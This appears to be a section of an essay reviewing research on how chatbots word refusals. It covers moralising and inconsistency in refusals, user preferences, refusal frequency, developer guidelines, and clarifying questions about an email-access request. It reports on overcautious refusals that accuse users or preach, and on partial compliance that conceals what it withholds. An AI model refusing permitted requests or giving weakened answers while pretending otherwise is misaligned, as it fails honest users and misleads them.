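Li and colleagues found that models adapt their refusals to the kind of harm, but do not follow the principle of proportionality, under which they would criticise the worst requests most strongly. The models refused requests involving sexual and violent crimes most firmly and offered the least alternative help, but did not use their most critical language for them. They expressed sympathy or concern more often for sex-related crimes (23%) than for hate (8%).

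Some of this sympathy may make the refusal harsher. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested that a person with thoughts of harming others should see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues argue that such advice can be as face-threatening as open criticism, because it treats the request as a sign of illness. The advice could also help the rare person to whom it applies. The labels don't distinguish formulaic concern from well-judged concern.

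The opposite problem arises with suicide and self-harm. Models were most sympathetic on these topics, but about 40% of refusals still presented the user's request or intention as wrong. Li and colleagues contrast this with clinical guidance that recommends a nonjudgmental attitude, and with research linking self-harm to shame. Severity is a poor guide to wording a refusal here, because the possible harm is very great but the user may deserve no blame. The robot experiments offer little guidance either, since every request in them was an attempt to wrong someone else.

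A user in distress may also have been confiding in the chatbot for some time before it refuses. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals in mental health support are part of a continuing experience and can't be understood as single events. Most other evidence on refusals by robots and chatbots comes from single replies.

Models other than those Li and colleagues tested also use moral language. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to raise the stakes of the exchange despite opening with an apology.

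Chatbots can also be inconsistent in how they refuse. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that models' refusals of political requests ranged from very short replies with no explanation to ones that cited law, policy or safety. One reply from Claude Opus 4 included a warning that using materials critical of governments in protests could put individuals at risk. The board suggests that such differences could confuse users. A person who gets a legal reason from one model and no reason from another can't easily tell whether the request was unlawful or just unwelcome to one company.

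### What users prefer

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of refusal styles in *As an AI language model, I cannot*. They ran two studies, one on requests a chatbot technically could not fulfil and one on requests its policies restricted. Participants judged four styles of denial: baseline (a brief denial without a reason), factual, diverting and opinionated. They found the baseline more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles, and they generally appreciated the diverting style.

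Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, also examined whether people judge a refusal differently when they mean well, a question that matters more for chatbots than for robots. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each eight exchanges with chatbots. The requests were neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. A participant asking for classic jokes, for example, might want them for a light-hearted book or to use against a particular group.

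Half of the exchanges ended in a full answer, and the other half in one of four replies that the researchers classed as refusals.

| Reply | What it does | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaborating | Worst, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | In between |
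| Explanation | Declines and gives a reason | In between, slightly better than redirection, particularly for transparency |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details, and never says that it is declining | Best of the four, with less than half the loss of a direct refusal on the positive measures |

People preferred full answers to all of these, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Satisfaction alone is therefore a poor guide to the right reply, because a chatbot that helps everybody would score well on it.

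Zheng and colleagues conclude that the style of the reply matters far more than the user's motive. But the participants were acting out assigned motives, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in role. A person with an ordinary interest in jokes may rate an unhelpful answer much the same whatever motive they are assigned. A further analysis complicates the conclusion, because refusals drew a more negative reaction from participants with harmful motives than from those with innocent ones. If real users react the same way, that difference is hardly a defect in the refusals.

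One result resembles the robot findings on permissibility. The chatbot's reply strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive. Zheng and colleagues suggest that what models do may shape what people think models should do. However, participants were judging how the chatbot had handled the ethics of a request, not whether it is acceptable to use a joke to offend people. Someone who is pleased with an answer may also rate it highly on everything, including ethics. The result is a reason to repeat the robot experiments with chatbots, but only weak evidence of how they would turn out.

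Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models, which seldom used partial compliance. This may be partly due to the reward models that companies use in training, which score possible replies so that the language model learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. Of the six reward models they examined, several gave direct refusals their top score when the user had a harmful motive, and partial compliance often came last among the refusals. These scores conflict with users' preferences, though developers may want reward models to favour open refusals when the user has a harmful motive.

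### How often a chatbot refuses

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied how often a chatbot refused, which the robot experiments never did. The study involved 599 people in the United States and a chatbot that answered 18 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and others were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. For some participants, the chatbot also refused two or four questions, saying it was unable to answer. Half of the people who saw refusals also received a reason, either that the chatbot had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

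| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when the chatbot refused twice, but the smaller gain with four refusals could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how much explanations can help when refusals are frequent. But people may have tired of the stock phrases rather than the refusals, since the four-refusal group saw each of the two reasons twice and the two-refusal group saw each only once. A test with four different reasons could separate these interpretations, which would matter to companies whose chatbots repeat one approved sentence.

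The participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Sometimes saying "I don't know" did not make the chatbot more credible, since participants considered its other answers no more accurate when it did so.

These refusals were for lack of knowledge, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a moral reason. As in the other two studies, though, people wanted more than a bare "no". The findings differ on what to add, since diverting the user did well in Wester and colleagues' study, while Zheng and colleagues found explanation slightly better than redirection.

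Partial compliance did best of the refusals in the chatbot study, although it avoids saying no. "What a thing to say" also avoids saying no, but it did badly in the pay-code experiments with robots, probably because it gave no clear answer. The obvious difference is that partial compliance gives the user some information, whereas the robot's remark gave Riley none. These results therefore don't show that people prefer a vague reply. Participants in the chatbot study also saw only one reply to each request. Someone who asks again and gets another general answer may begin to suspect that the chatbot is withholding something.

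Zheng and colleagues say partial compliance creates an illusion of compliance, so it can be criticized as deceptive for the same reason as a robot that only pretends to accept an order. If the robot findings carry over, partial compliance may also suggest that nothing was wrong with the request, because the reply contains no objection. Nobody has tested this with a chatbot.

### What developers ask of their models

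A model can give partial help and still say what it is leaving out. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed safe completion, which Li and colleagues describe as addressing the need behind a request while leaving out harmful details. Among refusals by OpenAI's models, the share that gave substantive help of another kind rose from 7% for GPT-4o to 66% for GPT-5, then fell to 39% for GPT-5.3. The share that offered help with something else rose from 4% to 52% to 85% across the same models. Safe completion would be expected to produce the rise from 7% to 66%, but the models differ in too many ways to credit one training method.

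The companies also publish general instructions for their models. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant should not accuse users of bad intent without grounds and should remain polite when it declines. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats unrequested moralising and assuming bad intent on little evidence as faults. It allows Claude to decline without explaining why, but not to give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending otherwise, which would rule out disguised partial compliance.

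Li and colleagues used prompts chosen to be harmful, so a model that called a request wrong was not necessarily assuming the worst about an innocent person. How often models did this may therefore not conflict with the guidance against preaching. That guidance is easier to test on requests that could be either innocent or harmful, where people who have done nothing wrong could be accused or refused unnecessarily.

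### Asking "which one?" and asking "what for?"

A chatbot that isn't sure whether to help can ask a question, and which question it asks affects what the user infers. Suppose one person types, "How do I get into my mother's email account?" The mother may have died, may have asked for help with a forgotten password, or may not know that her child wants to read her messages. Another person types, "Help me read my ex-girlfriend's email without her finding out." The table lists three possible replies to each.

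| Reply | Mother's account | Ex-girlfriend's account |
|---|---|---|
| "Which email service does she use?" | Implies that the chatbot will help, whatever the reason | Implies that it will help someone spy |
| "What do you need access for?" | Implies that help depends on the reason | Implies that a good reason might still turn up |
| "I won't help anyone get into an account without the owner's permission." | Tells an innocent person what the limit is, but not what to do next | Gives a clear answer |

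The first question is about which target the user has in mind, like the robot's question about which cash box to steal. It implies that help will follow once the details are settled.

The second question, about the purpose, implies that the chatbot would help for some purposes and not for others. In the mother's case this may be accurate, since a good reason exists and the chatbot has no information yet on whether the user has it.

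The user reveals the purpose in the second request, so asking "What for?" suggests that a better story could justify secretly reading someone's email. A purpose question is appropriate only when some believable answer would change the reply. Here no answer would, and the plain refusal is the only one of the three replies that doesn't suggest one might.

This analysis is an inference from the theory of implicature and from the robot experiments, which didn't test a purpose question. Zheng and colleagues didn't include clarifying questions among their replies either, though they mention chatbots that ask for clarification as a subject for later work.

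The danger of implying a willingness to help may be greater for a chatbot than for a robot in one respect, because many ordinary requests lack details and a helpful chatbot has good reason to ask for them. A model that has learned to ask "Which email service?" whenever somebody mentions an account could ask before checking whose account it is. The robot software DIARC originally had the same fault.

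Asking users the purpose of a request can sound like an accusation, particularly to someone whose mother has just died. Users can also easily lie, and a chatbot usually can't check their answers. A user who is refused after giving one reason can start a new conversation and give another. If 950 of every 1,000 people who ask about a parent's account are honest, and half of the other 50 invent a convincing story, the question stops 25 dishonest people while delaying 950 honest ones.

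Whether it is worth asking about a user's purpose depends on what the chatbot would hand over. In the case of the mother's account, the chatbot could instead explain how to contact the email provider, which can require proof of identity or of a death. An honest user can follow that advice at once, while a dishonest one would still have to get past the provider. Asking is more justified when the chatbot's answer is all a person would need to do harm, but a user who lies about their purpose can then also do more damage.
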